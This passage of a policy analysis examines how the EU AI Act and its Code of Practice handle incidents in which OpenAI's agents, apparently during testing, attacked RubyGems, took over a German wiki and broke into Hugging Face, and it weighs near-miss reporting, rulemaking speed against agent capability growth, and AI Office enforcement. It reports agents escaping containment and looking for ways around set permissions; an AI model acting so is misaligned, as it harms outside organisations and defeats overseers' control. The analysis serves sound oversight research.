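The RubyGems incident is a weaker case for reporting. OpenAI says its agents did nothing harmful. The researchers say the agents tried to exploit a flaw, but a failed attempt does not lead to any of the listed harms. Soares writes that the Act required a report, while Euractiv notes that the law is not entirely clear about how serious an incident must be. Euractiv's caution seems right. OpenAI may have been within its rights not to file, but it was judging its own agents, and the public would not have known about the incident if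 outside researchers had not published.

The wiki case is the furthest from the definition. In *OpenAI Filed A Serious Incident Report It May Not Have Owed* (2026), Hennis, a consultant, finds that none of the four harms clearly applies to a dormant website full of agents' messages. TNW adds that the Code has no obvious deadline for reporting a model that behaves in unintended ways without causing measurable damage. TNW's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks* reports that OpenAI followed its security procedures for the Hugging Face case but treated the wiki case as misalignment, meaning behaviour its developers did not intend.

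OpenAI nevertheless sent the European Commission a report on the wiki. Hennis offers two reasons why a company might report without having to. Under the Code, reporting is not an admission of wrongdoing, which makes filing less risky. OpenAI had also just promised to disclose more, so a narrow reading of the Act would have looked bad. If that is right, publicity influenced the decision at least as much as the legal definition did.

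### When the AI Office found out

*AI Goes Off Script* (Fischer and Presta, 2026) observes that companies now decide how, when and what to report after such incidents. The information companies gave the AI Office varied a good deal.

| Case | When it happened | How it became public | What the AI Office received |
|---|---|---|---|
| RubyGems | May 2026 | Outside researchers, September | No formal report |
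| German wiki | Spring 2026 | Outside researchers, 4 September | A report, on an undisclosed date |
| Hugging Face | July 2026 | Hugging Face, 16 July; OpenAI named itself on 21 July | A report from OpenAI, after advance notice |
| Anthropic and three organisations | Summer 2026 | Anthropic | Advance notice from Anthropic |
| Gemini and three companies | Not disclosed | Google, 18 September | Not publicly known |

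Reporting went best in the Hugging Face case. On 16 July Hugging Face disclosed an attack "by an autonomous AI agent" without knowing whose agent it was, and five days later OpenAI said its models were responsible (The Record, *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*). On 31 July a Commission official told reporters that OpenAI and Anthropic had each informed the Commission before their incidents became public. For OpenAI, this presumably means before it named itself on 21 July, since Hugging Face had already made the attack public. Whether OpenAI met the five-day deadline depends on when it recognised its own agents. If it did so only on reading Hugging Face's statement, it had until 21 July, but if its staff noticed during the attack, the deadline was earlier.

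A Commission spokesperson confirmed in September that the AI Office knew of the RubyGems incident and was in contact with OpenAI, but had received no formal report. The spokesperson did not say when the Office first heard of the incident. The order of events suggests that the Office may have learned about it from the researchers' publication, some four months after it happened.

Sources conflict on whether OpenAI reported the wiki incident. Euractiv wrote on 18 September that it had not. But Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier, quoted in Reuters' *OpenAI has sent EU incident report on hijacked German website, Commission says* on 7 September, told reporters that day that an incident report had arrived. Regnier's statement is the better evidence because he is a named official speaking on the record. He would not say when OpenAI had sent the report. The Act requires reporting "without undue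 delay", and Reuters found that OpenAI's leadership had known about the wiki for weeks before saying anything publicly.

By then the AI Office had sent its first formal information requests, and Uuk reports that in late November the Commission was still questioning OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents. Nobody has published a finding that either company broke the Act.

### A duty to report near-misses

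A broader rule would also cover near-misses, meaning events that could have caused grave harm but did not. Wei and Heim (2025), in *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, include near-misses in their definition of incidents. They note that in July 2025 only the EU and China required reports of incidents involving general-purpose AI. EU aviation law already covers near-misses by requiring airlines and pilots to report certain events that could have endangered an aircraft, even if it landed safely.

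Hennis points out that the Act never mentions near-misses, whereas the Code's safety chapter refers to them in three measures. Signatories must consider information about near-misses when they look for systemic risks, and near-misses can require them to reassess their safety framework or update a model report. When a provider reports a serious incident, it must include any connected pattern of near-misses it has detected. But a near-miss alone does not require a report to the AI Office.

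The events of 2026 are a good reason to change that. According to Zhang's essay, safety experts found that OpenAI's staff had noticed unusual communication between agents during testing in May and had let the training run continue. If developers had been required to report near-misses, the AI Office might have learned of this and the RubyGems case about two months before the attack on Hugging Face. The Office did not yet have its enforcement powers, but could have asked questions and warned other developers to check their own tests.

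Much would depend on the wording. A duty to report every blocked attempt by every agent would overwhelm the AI Office with reports, because a single test can involve hundreds of agents. A narrower duty could apply whenever an agent enters another organisation's system without permission, whatever the damage. That would cover the Hugging Face incident and those at Anthropic and Google. It would probably miss the wiki incident, because anyone may edit the wiki, and perhaps the RubyGems one, if the agents only downloaded what was already public. A duty to report whenever an agent acts on outside systems beyond the limits its developer set for the test would cover all five cases, and a developer could apply it without first estimating the harm.

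A near-miss rule would also give companies a reason to look less closely, since they would have to report whatever they found. The Act's independent experts already fear that many incidents go unreported. Outsiders revealed both the wiki and the RubyGems cases. TNW notes that no existing monitoring had caught the wiki takeover, although the Code suggests watching public forums as one way to follow a model's use after release. A wider duty would therefore need to give some protection to companies that report promptly and let the AI Office check the logs of those that report nothing.

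The rule would also have to cover unreleased models expressly, or the dispute over the testing exemption would start again. Illinois and California have begun to extend their rules to models in development. Zhang reports that an Illinois law lists development among the activities that trigger its rules, and that California's SB 53, a law on frontier models, counts retraining towards its compute threshold. The main disclosure duties in both states still begin with deployment, so a developer there can also withhold much of what happens in a test.

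## How fast the rules can be changed, and how fast agents improve

The AI Office could add a duty to report near-misses to a revised Code of Practice, which would apply only to the companies that sign it, or lawmakers could amend the Act, which would bind every developer. The Act's other gaps on agents raise similar choices between routes that differ greatly in speed and legal force.

| Route | Who decides | Time limits in the Act | Time taken in practice |
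|---|---|---|---|
| Guidelines | The Commission | Deadlines for some guidelines | Classification guidelines: due in February 2026, draft in May, no final version in early December |
| Code of Practice | The AI Office, with outside experts; companies choose whether to sign | 2 May 2025 for the first version; none for revisions | Nine months of drafting, to July 2025 |
| Delegated acts | The Commission, unless Parliament or the Council objects | Three months for objections, extendable by three | The compute threshold still has its original value |
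| Harmonised standards | European standards bodies, at the Commission's request | None | Requested in May 2023, expected in late 2026 |
| Amendment of the Act | Parliament and the Council, on a proposal from the Commission | None | Digital Omnibus: 19 November 2025 to 29 June 2026 |

### Guidelines and the Code of Practice

Guidelines should be the fastest route, because they explain the Act without changing it and the Commission can write them itself without a vote in Parliament. The Commission's guidelines on high-risk classification were due by 2 February 2026, but even the draft was more than three months late. The final version was still unfinished in early December 2026, 18 months after the Commission began consulting the public on the high-risk rules on 6 June 2025. McCann FitzGerald reports that the Commission published the final guidelines on transparency on 20 July 2026, 13 days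 before most of the transparency duties began to apply.

The Omnibus gave the Commission more guidelines to write. Under the text reproduced by the Future of Life Institute, the Commission's guidelines must now also cover Article 26, which sets out the duties of deployers such as the hotel chain in Lyon. Guidelines on the overlap between the Act and product safety law are due by 1 August 2027, and guidance on monitoring systems after sale is due by 2 September 2027. Lawmakers did not ask for guidelines on agents, although the Commission could cover agents in any of these documents.

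The Code of Practice took nine months to draft, and the AI Office published it about two months after the Act's deadline of 2 May 2025. The next version could take effect with less formality. The Commission could previously approve a code by implementing act, a formal decision that involves a committee of member states. Since the Omnibus, it only has to publish an assessment of whether the code is adequate, after considering the AI Board's opinion. In the text adopted by the Council of the EU, lawmakers justified this by noting that codes have "limited legal effect" and do not give a presumption of conformity, which had been uncertain for the Code. The drawback is that the AI Office can revise the Code fairly quickly only because nobody has to sign it.

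### What the Commission can change by itself

A delegated act is a binding rule by which the Commission amends less essential parts of a law, under a power lawmakers have given it. Parliament and the Council cannot rewrite a delegated act, but either can block it. Under Article 97, as amended by the Omnibus, they have three months to object after the Commission notifies them, and either can extend this period by another three. If both say early that they will not object, the act can enter into force sooner. The Commission holds the power for five years from 1 August 2024. The power renews automatically unless Parliament or the Council opposes this, and either can revoke it at any time.

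These limits cover only the end of the process. The Commission must first gather evidence, consult experts from the member states and write the text, and the Act sets no deadline for that work.

The Commission can use delegated acts to change the compute threshold for models with systemic risk (Article 51(3)) and the criteria for designating models below that threshold (Annex XIII). The Omnibus left both powers intact. The Commission could therefore add a measure of models' performance as agents to the criteria without new legislation, perhaps within a year.

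The Commission's power over Annex III, the list of high-risk uses, is narrower. Under Article 7 of the AI Act, the Commission can add a use only if it falls within one of the eight existing areas and poses at least as much risk as the uses already listed. An agent that decides which employees to send on a training course might qualify, because employment is one of the areas. A general coding agent would not, because software development is not one of them, and only Parliament and the Council can add a new area.

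It is also unclear whether the Commission can use this power yet. Article 7 is in the part of the Act that the Omnibus postponed, so on a literal reading the power to update the list, like the list itself, does not apply until 2 December 2027. But Article 97 grants the power from August 2024, and the Commission has written that revision of the rules can begin before the high-risk rules apply.

### Three and a half years for standards

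Harmonised standards take longest. The Commission asked the European standards bodies for them in May 2023. Nannini and colleagues found that by January 2026 only one of the main drafts, on quality management, had completed its public enquiry, the stage at which outsiders can comment. In October 2025, the standards bodies had announced exceptional measures aimed at finishing in the last quarter of 2026. For six of the most delayed drafts, they decided to skip the final vote and publish after a positive vote at the enquiry stage.

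Even with that shortcut, some of the standards will almost certainly miss the target, because the separate projects on accuracy and robustness began only in August 2026. The Omnibus also adds to the workload by requiring the Commission to request further standards that let companies comply with the Act and product safety law together.

Slow drafting has already affected what the standards contain on agents. Nannini and colleagues describe two sources that would have helped the drafters of the cybersecurity standard: a survey of attacks on agents and a list, published by the software security non-profit OWASP, of the ten main threats to them. Both appeared after the drafting cycle, and the working documents did not yet reflect them. Some of the delay is justified because companies, researchers and national bodies all have to agree on the text, and a standard that few engineers accept would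 be of little use. But a list of attacks on agents can go out of date in months.

When standards are late, the Act lets the Commission adopt common specifications, which are technical rules of its own. Companies that follow them are presumed to comply, as they are with standards. The specifications were not ready in time for August 2026 either.

### A yearly review based on old evidence

The Act requires regular checks on whether its lists still fit the technology. Under *Article 112*, the European Commission must assess every year whether to amend Annex III or the list of prohibited practices. By 2 August 2028 it must report on whether Annex III needs new areas, and by 2 August 2029 it must report on the Act as a whole. A review can lead to a delegated act or a proposal for a new law, but it does not itself change any rule.

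The first annual review, the European Commission's *Report adopted pursuant to Article 112(1) of Regulation (EU) 2024/1689* (2026), appeared on 20 May 2026, almost 22 months after the Act entered into force. It drew on 547 responses to the public consultation, meetings with member states, and 3,791 incidents that an OECD database had collected from news reports. The incidents dated from January 2024 to 31 May 2025, so the newest was nearly a year old when the report came out.

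About a fifth of respondents to the consultation suggested adding to Annex III. The Commission proposed no additions but marked several kinds of system for monitoring, including AI companions and debt collection software. The report does not discuss AI agents. One member state suggested banning AI systems intended to develop or distribute malware, but the Commission thought other EU laws seemed to cover the danger sufficiently. The Commission also set aside incidents that had caused no harm and posed only hypothetical risks. If it used a similar method for 2026, it could miss some of the break-ins by agents during testing.

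Member states had good reason to be cautious because they had little experience with the bans and none with the high-risk rules. The Commission expects to learn more once companies and authorities have applied them. But postponing the high-risk rules also postpones that experience. When the Commission reports on new areas for Annex III in August 2028, the rules for the existing areas will have applied for only eight months.

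### Why the Omnibus postponed the rules

The Digital Omnibus shows how fast the EU can amend the Act itself. The Commission proposed it on 19 November 2025, Parliament adopted its position on 16 June 2026, and the Council approved the law on 29 June, a little over seven months after the proposal. A briefing on Mondaq reports that negotiators had expected a deal in late April but disagreed about how to treat products already covered by EU safety law. The Omnibus entered into force on 27 July, six days before the high-risk rules for the uses in Annex III had been due to apply.

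Lawmakers said they postponed those rules because standards, common specifications and other guidance were late, and so were the national authorities meant to enforce the Act. Companies would have had to meet requirements such as "appropriate" accuracy without an official explanation of what that meant. Lawmakers expected this to raise costs significantly, and they also feared that countries would apply the rules differently. A small firm such as the one in Dublin might have paid for an assessment in 2026 and had to repeat much of the work once the standards appeared.

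There are strong objections to the delay, however. Harmonised standards are voluntary, and many of the Act's requirements are clear enough for companies to start on without them. A recruitment firm, for example, can already keep logs and test whether its agent marks down people with career gaps. The delay also shifts the burden of late preparation from companies to the people their systems assess, who must wait another 16 months for the protections. And it puts companies that prepared for August 2026 at a disadvantage against competitors that did not.

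The exemption for systems already on sale makes the delay longer for some applicants. Lawmakers specified that the exemption depends on when a company sold the first unit of a given type and model, so it also covers further units sold after December 2027. This may help makers of agents less than makers of simpler software, because they will usually want to replace an agent's underlying model with a better one within months, and a change of that size could well end the exemption.

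The Commission originally proposed that the rules for Annex III start six months after it confirmed that the standards and other support were ready, and on 2 December 2027 at the latest. The final law keeps only the December 2027 date. Companies can plan around a fixed date more easily, but applicants will gain nothing if the standards are ready in early 2027.

The Omnibus also banned AI systems that generate sexual images of people without their consent. The ban took effect on 2 December 2026, just over a year after the Commission proposed the Omnibus, which shows that lawmakers can tighten the Act quickly when they agree on a danger. The ban covers systems made to produce such images, and any other system that can foreseeably and repeatedly produce them and lacks reasonable safeguards, whatever its provider says it is for. Lawmakers could write a similar rule for agents that can delete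 files or make payments, but the Omnibus does not include one.

### How fast agents improve

The best-known measure of progress in agents is METR's time horizon. METR gives models a large set of tasks, mostly in software, and rates the difficulty of each by how long it takes a skilled person. A model with a 50% time horizon of five hours succeeds about half the time on tasks that take a person five hours, though the model itself may need much less time.

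A METR researcher wrote in *I underestimated AI capabilities again* that early in 2026 the longest measured horizon was about five hours, for Claude Opus 4.5. Anthropic had released that model in the week after the Commission proposed the Omnibus. The trend since 2019 implied somewhat less than 20 hours by the end of 2026, but the actual figure was about twice that. METR published its latest measurements on 20 November 2026, and Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, reports that models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can now finish tasks that take a person about a working week. Horizons now double roughly every 3.6 months, compared with about every seven months in METR's first data set, published in March 2025.

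The length of the tasks is much less certain than the trend. METR (2026) acknowledged in January that it had timed people on only 5 of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more and had estimated the rest. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, the pseudonymous writer ErnestScribbler (2026) reanalysed the trend, allowing for errors in these human times. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, but the horizons could be wrong by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) titled METR's November update *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* and warned in the same title that these capabilities are getting harder to measure.

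Agents are also weaker at work that a computer cannot check. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR asked models to design new tests for AI, and its staff considered none of the designs useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) goes further and argues that METR's tasks are much tidier than real work. He compares task lengths extrapolated from METR's chart with data that OpenAI and Google have published on how their own staff use AI. At a success rate of 80%, the extrapolated lengths are 33 times those in OpenAI's data and 41 times those in Google's. A constant gap would not affect the doubling time, but Naam finds that the gap is growing, so 3.6 months is probably too short for ordinary office work.

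Progress in cybersecurity has been at least as fast. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, runs simulated company networks for agents to attack. A model first beat its small, weakly defended network in April 2026. On 1 December the institute reported that two OpenAI models had compromised its hardest network in every completed run. Nobody was actively defending that network, and a mistake in the set-up gave the models extra access at the start, so a real company might have stopped the models. But the advance from the first result to the second took less than eight months, about as long as the Omnibus took.

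### Comparing the two speeds

A simple formula shows how much longer agents' tasks become while the EU changes a rule:

growth = 2^(T/d)

T is the time the change takes and d is the doubling time, both in months. The Code took nine months to draft, so with a doubling time of 3.6 months, growth is 2^(9/3.6) = 2^2.5, or about 5.7. An agent that could complete a one-week task (in working time) at the start of drafting could complete a task of nearly six weeks by the end. The table also gives the result for the older doubling time of seven months, as a more cautious estimate.

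| Change | Time taken (months) | Growth if d = 3.6 | Growth if d = 7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delegated act, normal objection period only | 3 | 1.8 | 1.3 |
| Delegated act, extended objection period only | 6 | 3.2 | 1.8 |
| Omnibus, from proposal to adoption | 7.3 | 4.1 | 2.1 |
| Drafting of the Code of Practice | 9 | 5.7 | 2.4 |
| Annual review, from the newest incident to the report | 11.6 | 9.3 | 3.2 |
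| Classification guidelines, from consultation to early December 2026 | 18 | 32 | 5.9 |
| Harmonised standards, from request to December 2026 | 43 | about 3,900 | 71 |

The doubling time affects the slow routes much more than the fast ones. The figure of 3,900 for standards should not be taken literally. Horizons doubled more slowly in 2023 and 2024, so growth over the actual drafting period was much lower, and nobody knows whether the current pace will last another three and a half years. For the Code, a 10% error in the doubling time would only change the result from 5.7 to between 4.8 and 6.9.

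The formula gives a tenfold increase over about a year. The actual increase was eightfold, from five hours to 40, which is a reasonable match given that METR changed its set of tasks in between.

The high-risk rules for Annex III will start in December 2027, 16 months later than planned. If the length of tasks that models can handle keeps doubling every 3.6 months, recruitment agents on sale then will run on models that can handle tasks about 22 times as long as the models of August 2026 could (2^(16/3.6) ≈ 22). If it doubles every seven months, the tasks will be about five times as long.

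### What the calculation leaves out

Much of the Act does not need an update each time agents improve. The rule that a recruiter must be able to override a ranking applies equally to an agent that works for an hour and one that works for a week, and so does the Code's requirement for state-of-the-art testing. Because these rules are worded broadly, the large numbers in the table are less alarming than they look.

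Lists, thresholds and test methods go out of date much faster than broad duties. Examples include the threshold of 10^25 operations, the list in Annex III, and a standard that describes particular attacks on agents. Broad duties can also become harder to meet, even when their wording doesn't need to change. A recruiter can check ten decisions an hour, but may be unable to follow an agent that makes several thousand before anyone looks at its work.

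Task length is also a poor measure of risk. A refund agent that handles two-minute cases but has access to every customer's account can do more harm than an agent that spends a week on a market report. Harm depends on the agent's permissions, who is trying to misuse it and whether people can undo its actions. Risk can jump at a particular level of ability. An agent that completes nine of the ten steps of a break-in does far less damage than one that completes all ten, although the difference in task length may be small.

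The fastest possible procedure would not always be best, because the objection period lets elected politicians stop the Commission from extending a law on its own, and companies need rules that last long enough to build products around. The seven months that the Omnibus took would be tolerable for closing a gap such as the one for coding agents. But those months only start once the Commission proposes a change, and its first annual review did not mention agents.

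## Whether the model rules can be enforced in time

The EU can act on the most capable agents without changing any rule, because the developers of the underlying models already have duties under Articles 53 and 55. The Commission has been able to enforce those duties since 2 August 2026. Their effect now depends largely on how quickly the AI Office can use its powers against companies that replace their best model every few months.

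### A year of duties without penalties

The duties on providers of GPAI models took effect on 2 August 2025, a year before the Commission could enforce them. Article 113 created this gap by setting different start dates for different parts of the Act. Chapter V, which contains the duties, was among the first parts to apply. Chapter IX, which contains the powers to investigate providers, followed a year later with most of the Act. Article 113 also delayed Article 101, which covers fines for these providers, until August 2026.

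The year gave companies time to prepare their documents and the AI Office time to hire. *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* describes supervision during that time as very cooperative. Its author, Mätzler, is a lawyer whose firm represents model providers in the EU, so he saw it from the companies' side.

In the meantime, the Commission planned to rely on the Act's Scientific Panel for alerts about dangerous models, as Bertuzzi (2025) reported in *EU Commission counts on scientific advisers to bridge AI models' enforcement gap* shortly before the duties took effect. The AI Office would then assess the risk with the limited tools it had. But the Commission did not appoint the panel's members until June 2026, so the panel could not send alerts for about ten of the twelve months.

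Article 111 gives providers of models that were on the market before 2 August 2025 even longer to comply, until 2 August 2027. The later deadline matters little for the leading developers' newest products, but companies may keep building agents on old open models for years. It might also cover some newer versions, because the Commission counts versions from one pre-training run as the same model. A provider could argue that a version released in 2026 is still the model it first sold in early 2025.

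The gap also affects what the Commission can do about the incidents of 2026. OpenAI's agents reached RubyGems, the German wiki and Hugging Face before the Commission had the power to fine, and EU law generally does not allow a penalty that was not in force at the time of the conduct. OpenAI could therefore contest a fine for the July break-in itself, even if a court agreed that the Act covers testing. The Commission would have a stronger case for penalising a failure that continued after 2 August, such as poor containment, or a misleading answer to its questions.

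### How a case proceeds

Suppose that in January 2027 the Dublin firm finds that its agent, running on the Californian developer's newest model, has started looking for ways around the permissions the firm set. The developer's documents do not mention this tendency, but the firm suspects the developer knew about it.

The Dublin firm can complain to the AI Office under Article 89 because it builds on the model. Its complaint must state the facts and the provisions it believes the developer has broken. An employee of the developer could instead use the secure whistleblower tool that the European Commission launched in August 2026. The Scientific Panel can send a qualified alert under Article 90 if it suspects that a model poses a concrete, identifiable risk at EU level. People who are harmed by an agent's mistakes but don't build on the model are in a weaker position. The AI Office's general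 complaint tool covers the AI systems it supervises, and neither the hotel chain nor its rejected applicants could use it to complain about the model. The Office doesn't have to open a case in response to any of these complaints, reports or alerts, and it can also open one without them.

Under Article 91, the Commission can request the documents that a developer has to keep and any other information it needs to check compliance. The request must state its purpose and set a deadline. The AI Office may first hold a less formal "structured dialogue" with the company. Refusing to answer a formal request is punishable on its own, as Stan (2026) points out in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*. To punish a refusal, the Commission doesn't have to prove that the model itself breaks the rules.

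Article 92 lets the AI Office test the model when the documents are not enough to judge compliance, or when it wants to investigate a systemic risk. It must first consult the AI Board, which represents the member states. The Commission can demand access through the developer's programming interface or other technical means, including source code, and the Office can bring in outside experts. In the example, testers could give the model a mailbox, forbid it to send anything, and see whether it tries to get a message out another way. Such a test would reveal less about an incident like the one in July, because the version available to testers may behave differently from the one that escaped.

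Under Article 93, the Commission can require a developer to meet its duties, to reduce a systemic risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall its model. It can require the developer to reduce a systemic risk only after an evaluation has raised a "serious and substantiated concern", so it cannot order new safeguards on the basis of an alarming news report alone. If the developer offers suitable commitments during a structured dialogue, the Commission can make them binding and close the matter, which would probably be the quickest way to get a result.

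Withdrawing a model is technically simple if customers use it over the internet, since the developer can switch off access in Europe, but not if people have already downloaded it.

The Commission can fine a provider that intentionally or negligently breaks the model rules up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 101*. The percentage becomes the higher figure once turnover passes €500 million. A developer with a turnover of €20 billion could be fined up to €600 million, while a start-up with a turnover of €30 million could in theory be fined €15 million, half its turnover. The Commission must keep the fine proportionate and take into account any commitments the company made under the Code of Practice.

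### What companies can contest

Article 94 gives model providers the procedural rights that companies have in EU product safety cases. The Commission must state the exact grounds for a measure and normally give the provider at least ten working days to respond before adopting it. In an urgent case, the Commission can act first and hear the provider afterwards. Before imposing a fine, the Commission must send the provider its preliminary findings and hear the provider's reply.

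The company can then appeal to the EU's General Court within two months, and from there to the Court of Justice on points of law. The judges can cancel, reduce or increase a fine. An appeal does not automatically suspend the Commission's decision, though the court can order a suspension. These proceedings can take more than seven years. The Commission fined Google in June 2017 for favouring its own shopping service in search results, and the Court of Justice gave the final judgment in September 2024.

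Court review is especially useful here because lawyers still disagree about whether the Act covers models in testing, and only the EU's courts can settle that question definitively. Courts can also correct the mistakes a small office will make when judging very technical evidence. But a developer that plans to contest a fine can expect to have replaced the model in question many times before it has to accept the result. Fines are therefore better suited to punishing a pattern of conduct than to stopping a dangerous model. To stop one, the Commission would need a restriction or a binding commitment.

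### From July to November 2026

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information to more than 30 providers on 24 August 2026, 22 days after it gained its powers. Mätzler reports that the requests were titled "Simple request for information", and that providers of models with systemic risk had to answer extra questions about Article 55. The requests covered cybersecurity, safety and copyright, according to Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*. Henna Virkkunen, the EU commissioner responsible for technology, told Euractiv about them but did not name the companies.

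OpenAI and Anthropic also received requests related to their agents' break-ins. Both companies had already handed over documents voluntarily, but the AI Office judged them insufficient, Constantin writes, citing Euronews.

Virkkunen described the first round of requests in two speeches in October. On 9 October, she opened a special meeting of the Scientific Panel, which the European Commission had called to discuss incidents of lost control, how far people can still monitor models, and AI that helps to improve itself. She said the requests had gone to providers of the most advanced models around the world. One question was whether the models run in environments they cannot break out of. Five days later, in Dublin, she said the requests covered security, external evaluation and the monitoring of how people use models.

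The European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*, published on 25 November, reports the newest known step. Since the October meeting, the panel had contributed questions to the requests to OpenAI and Anthropic. The companies had to list every time their models breached containment, say whether the EU was affected, and explain what they had changed as a result.

These questions go further than the duty to report serious incidents because they cover every breach, including those that harmed nobody. The AI Office has in effect used Article 91 to ask about near-misses that companies do not otherwise have to report. But it needs a reason before it can ask, and so far it has put these questions to two companies.

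The table counts the days from Hugging Face's first public statement about the attack.

| Date in 2026 | Step | Days since 16 July |
|---|---|---|
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the attack | 0 |
| 21 July | OpenAI says its models were responsible | 5 |
| 2 August | The Commission gains its enforcement powers | 17 |
| 24 August | First formal requests to providers | 39 |
| 11 September | A Commission spokesman publicly raises the possibility of a recall | 57 |
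| 9 October | Special meeting of the Scientific Panel | 85 |
| 14 October | Euronews reports the requests to OpenAI and Anthropic | 90 |
| 25 November | The Commission describes its questions about containment | 132 |

By early December the Commission had not announced an evaluation, a required measure or a fine in the case. OpenAI's flagship model in July was GPT-5.6 Sol, and the company has since released two successors, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra. If the length of tasks that agents can handle doubles every 3.6 months, it grew about 2.3-fold over the 132 days (2^(4.3/3.6)).

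This is not slow by the standards of EU enforcement. The AI Office had no formal powers for the first 17 days, and a large competition case can take years to decide. Some of the work also remains useful after new models come out. An answer about how OpenAI isolates its agents during testing is relevant to GPT-6.2 Astra, as long as the company still uses the same methods. Test results for a particular model go out of date much sooner. If the Office decided today to evaluate GPT-5.6 Sol, it would be examining a model two versions behind the one customers can buy.

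Moving from general questions to a judgement about one company seems to be the slow part. The Scientific Panel's questions about the incidents cannot have gone out before 9 October, twelve weeks after the attack became public. At its November meeting, the panel was still deciding the scope of its first work on evaluations, cyber risk and loss of control.

### Staff, pay and computing

The AI Office has grown steadily, but more slowly than its critics wanted. In *Getting serious about AI rules* (2024), Axel Voss, a member of the European Parliament, counted around 85 staff at the end of 2024 and wanted more than 200 people implementing the AI rules the following year. By late 2025, the European Commission counted more than 125, against a goal of 140.

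| When | Whole AI Office | People on safety or enforcement |
|---|---|---|
| December 2024 | About 85 | About 30 on implementing the Act |
| Late 2025 | More than 125 | – |
| June 2026 | More than 140 | More than 40 in the safety unit |
| July 2026 | 145 | 36 or 38 in the safety unit, 34 in regulation and compliance |

The June figures come from Virkkunen's answer to a question in the European Parliament, which Pisonero Hernández reported in *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office*. She added that most of the safety unit's staff had technical backgrounds, particularly in cybersecurity. In late July, Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*, gave the lower figure for the unit that evaluates models. Two days later, a Commission official gave Soares (2026) the figures of 145, 38 and 34 for *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as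 Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*. The small differences may reflect how each source counted. By any of these counts, a few dozen people have to question more than 30 providers, read model reports that can run to hundreds of pages, and test models themselves.

The Commission has proposed 38 more posts for the new enforcement tasks, but they depend on the EU budget for 2027. They would bring the total to about 183, still fewer than Voss wanted for 2025. In the preamble to the Omnibus, published in the Official Journal of the European Union, lawmakers wrote that the Commission should give the AI Office adequate staff, money and equipment, including enough permanent employees with technical expertise. But the same sentence leaves the budget procedure unaffected, so it does not guarantee any new posts.

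Pay makes recruitment harder. Salaries at the AI Office range from about $52,000 to $109,000 a year, compared with $126,000 to $175,000 at the UK AI Security Institute. The difference in take-home pay is probably smaller, because EU staff pay an EU tax instead of national income tax. Both bodies also compete for staff with the developers they examine, which can pay far more.

It is also unclear how much computing power the AI Office can use. This may not be a serious problem for most commercial models, because testers connect to models running on the developer's computers. The Office needs its own computers for models that anyone can download, and for tests that it does not want a developer to see in advance. Tests of agents are especially demanding, because each attempt at a long task may take hours and testers can learn little from one attempt about what an agent can do in fifty. The attack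 on Hugging Face involved hundreds of agents working together, which a handful of separate test runs could not reproduce.

The AI Office can get some of the expertise it lacks from outside. The Scientific Panel's members include researchers whose job is testing models. ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, also provides support, and Anthropic has offered the agency access to its Mythos model. The AI Office has appointed Alessandro Abate, a computer scientist at Oxford, as its lead scientific adviser on model testing, and its tender for outside technical help includes a separate part on agent safety, according to the European Commission. Contractors can run tests, but permanent staff still have to decide which tests to order, judge the results and defend the conclusions in court.

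Chloé Touzet of SaferAI, a non-profit that works on AI risk, told Soares that only about 35 people work on enforcement. With so few people, the order in which the Office takes up cases matters a great deal. Touzet wants them to concentrate on the few companies that develop the most capable models. This makes sense for systemic risks, since a model that can break into company networks unaided will probably come from one of those companies first. But under this approach, complaints like the Dublin firm's, about a vague document or an unhelpful developer, may wait a long time.

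### Who acts when an agent goes wrong

The AI Office's powers over models cover only part of an agent, because the tools and permissions belong to the system built around the model. The Omnibus revised Article 75 and added Article 75a to set out how the Office supervises the systems it is responsible for, mainly those whose provider also developed the model. The Office now has the powers of a market surveillance authority over these systems. The preamble mentions requests for information, on-site inspections, binding commitments, fines, and periodic penalties that can accumulate until a company complies.

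Articles 91 to 93 do not provide for on-site inspections of model providers, and Article 101 does not mention periodic penalties. So if OpenAI sells an agent built on its own model, the AI Office may have stronger powers over the agent than over the model. Those powers could help when a fault might lie in either the agent or the model. They would not help with an agent that OpenAI runs only in its own tests, because the rules on systems exempt it.

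The exceptions to the Office's sole authority include border management, according to CADE's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation enters into force*, so a national authority would supervise a border agency's AI agent even if the model's developer also built the agent.

A national authority also supervises the Dublin firm's agent, because the firm did not develop the model. If the authority suspects the Californian developer's model is at fault, it can ask the Commission to use its powers over the model under Article 88, but it cannot investigate the developer itself. For high-risk systems, the authority can also ask the AI Office under Article 75 for information about the model that it could not get on its own, and the Office must supply it within 30 days.

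The procedure is slower when a national authority wants the AI Office to act against a system that the Office supervises. The Office has up to four months to say whether it will investigate, and that deadline does not cover the investigation itself.

It makes sense to have one office for the largest developers because 27 authorities would otherwise each need staff able to evaluate the same few models, and a developer could receive 27 different answers about the same agent. The split causes trouble mainly where an agent combines one company's model with another's software, a setup many businesses use.

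Several member states also prepared late. They had to designate their authorities by 2 August 2025, but lawmakers cited the delay in setting up national supervision as one reason for the Omnibus in 2026. When enforcement began in August 2026, the Commission warned that its success would depend on countries designating their authorities properly and giving them enough resources.

For agents, the delay has so far done limited damage, because national authorities have little to enforce yet. They can check whether the Lyon shop's refund agent makes clear that it is a machine, and they can act on prohibited practices. They cannot check a recruitment agent against the high-risk requirements until December 2027. Then they will have to judge whether a provider can trace its agent's drift and whether its human oversight works, and an authority that starts hiring in late 2027 will not be ready to do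 that.

### Whether the threat is enough

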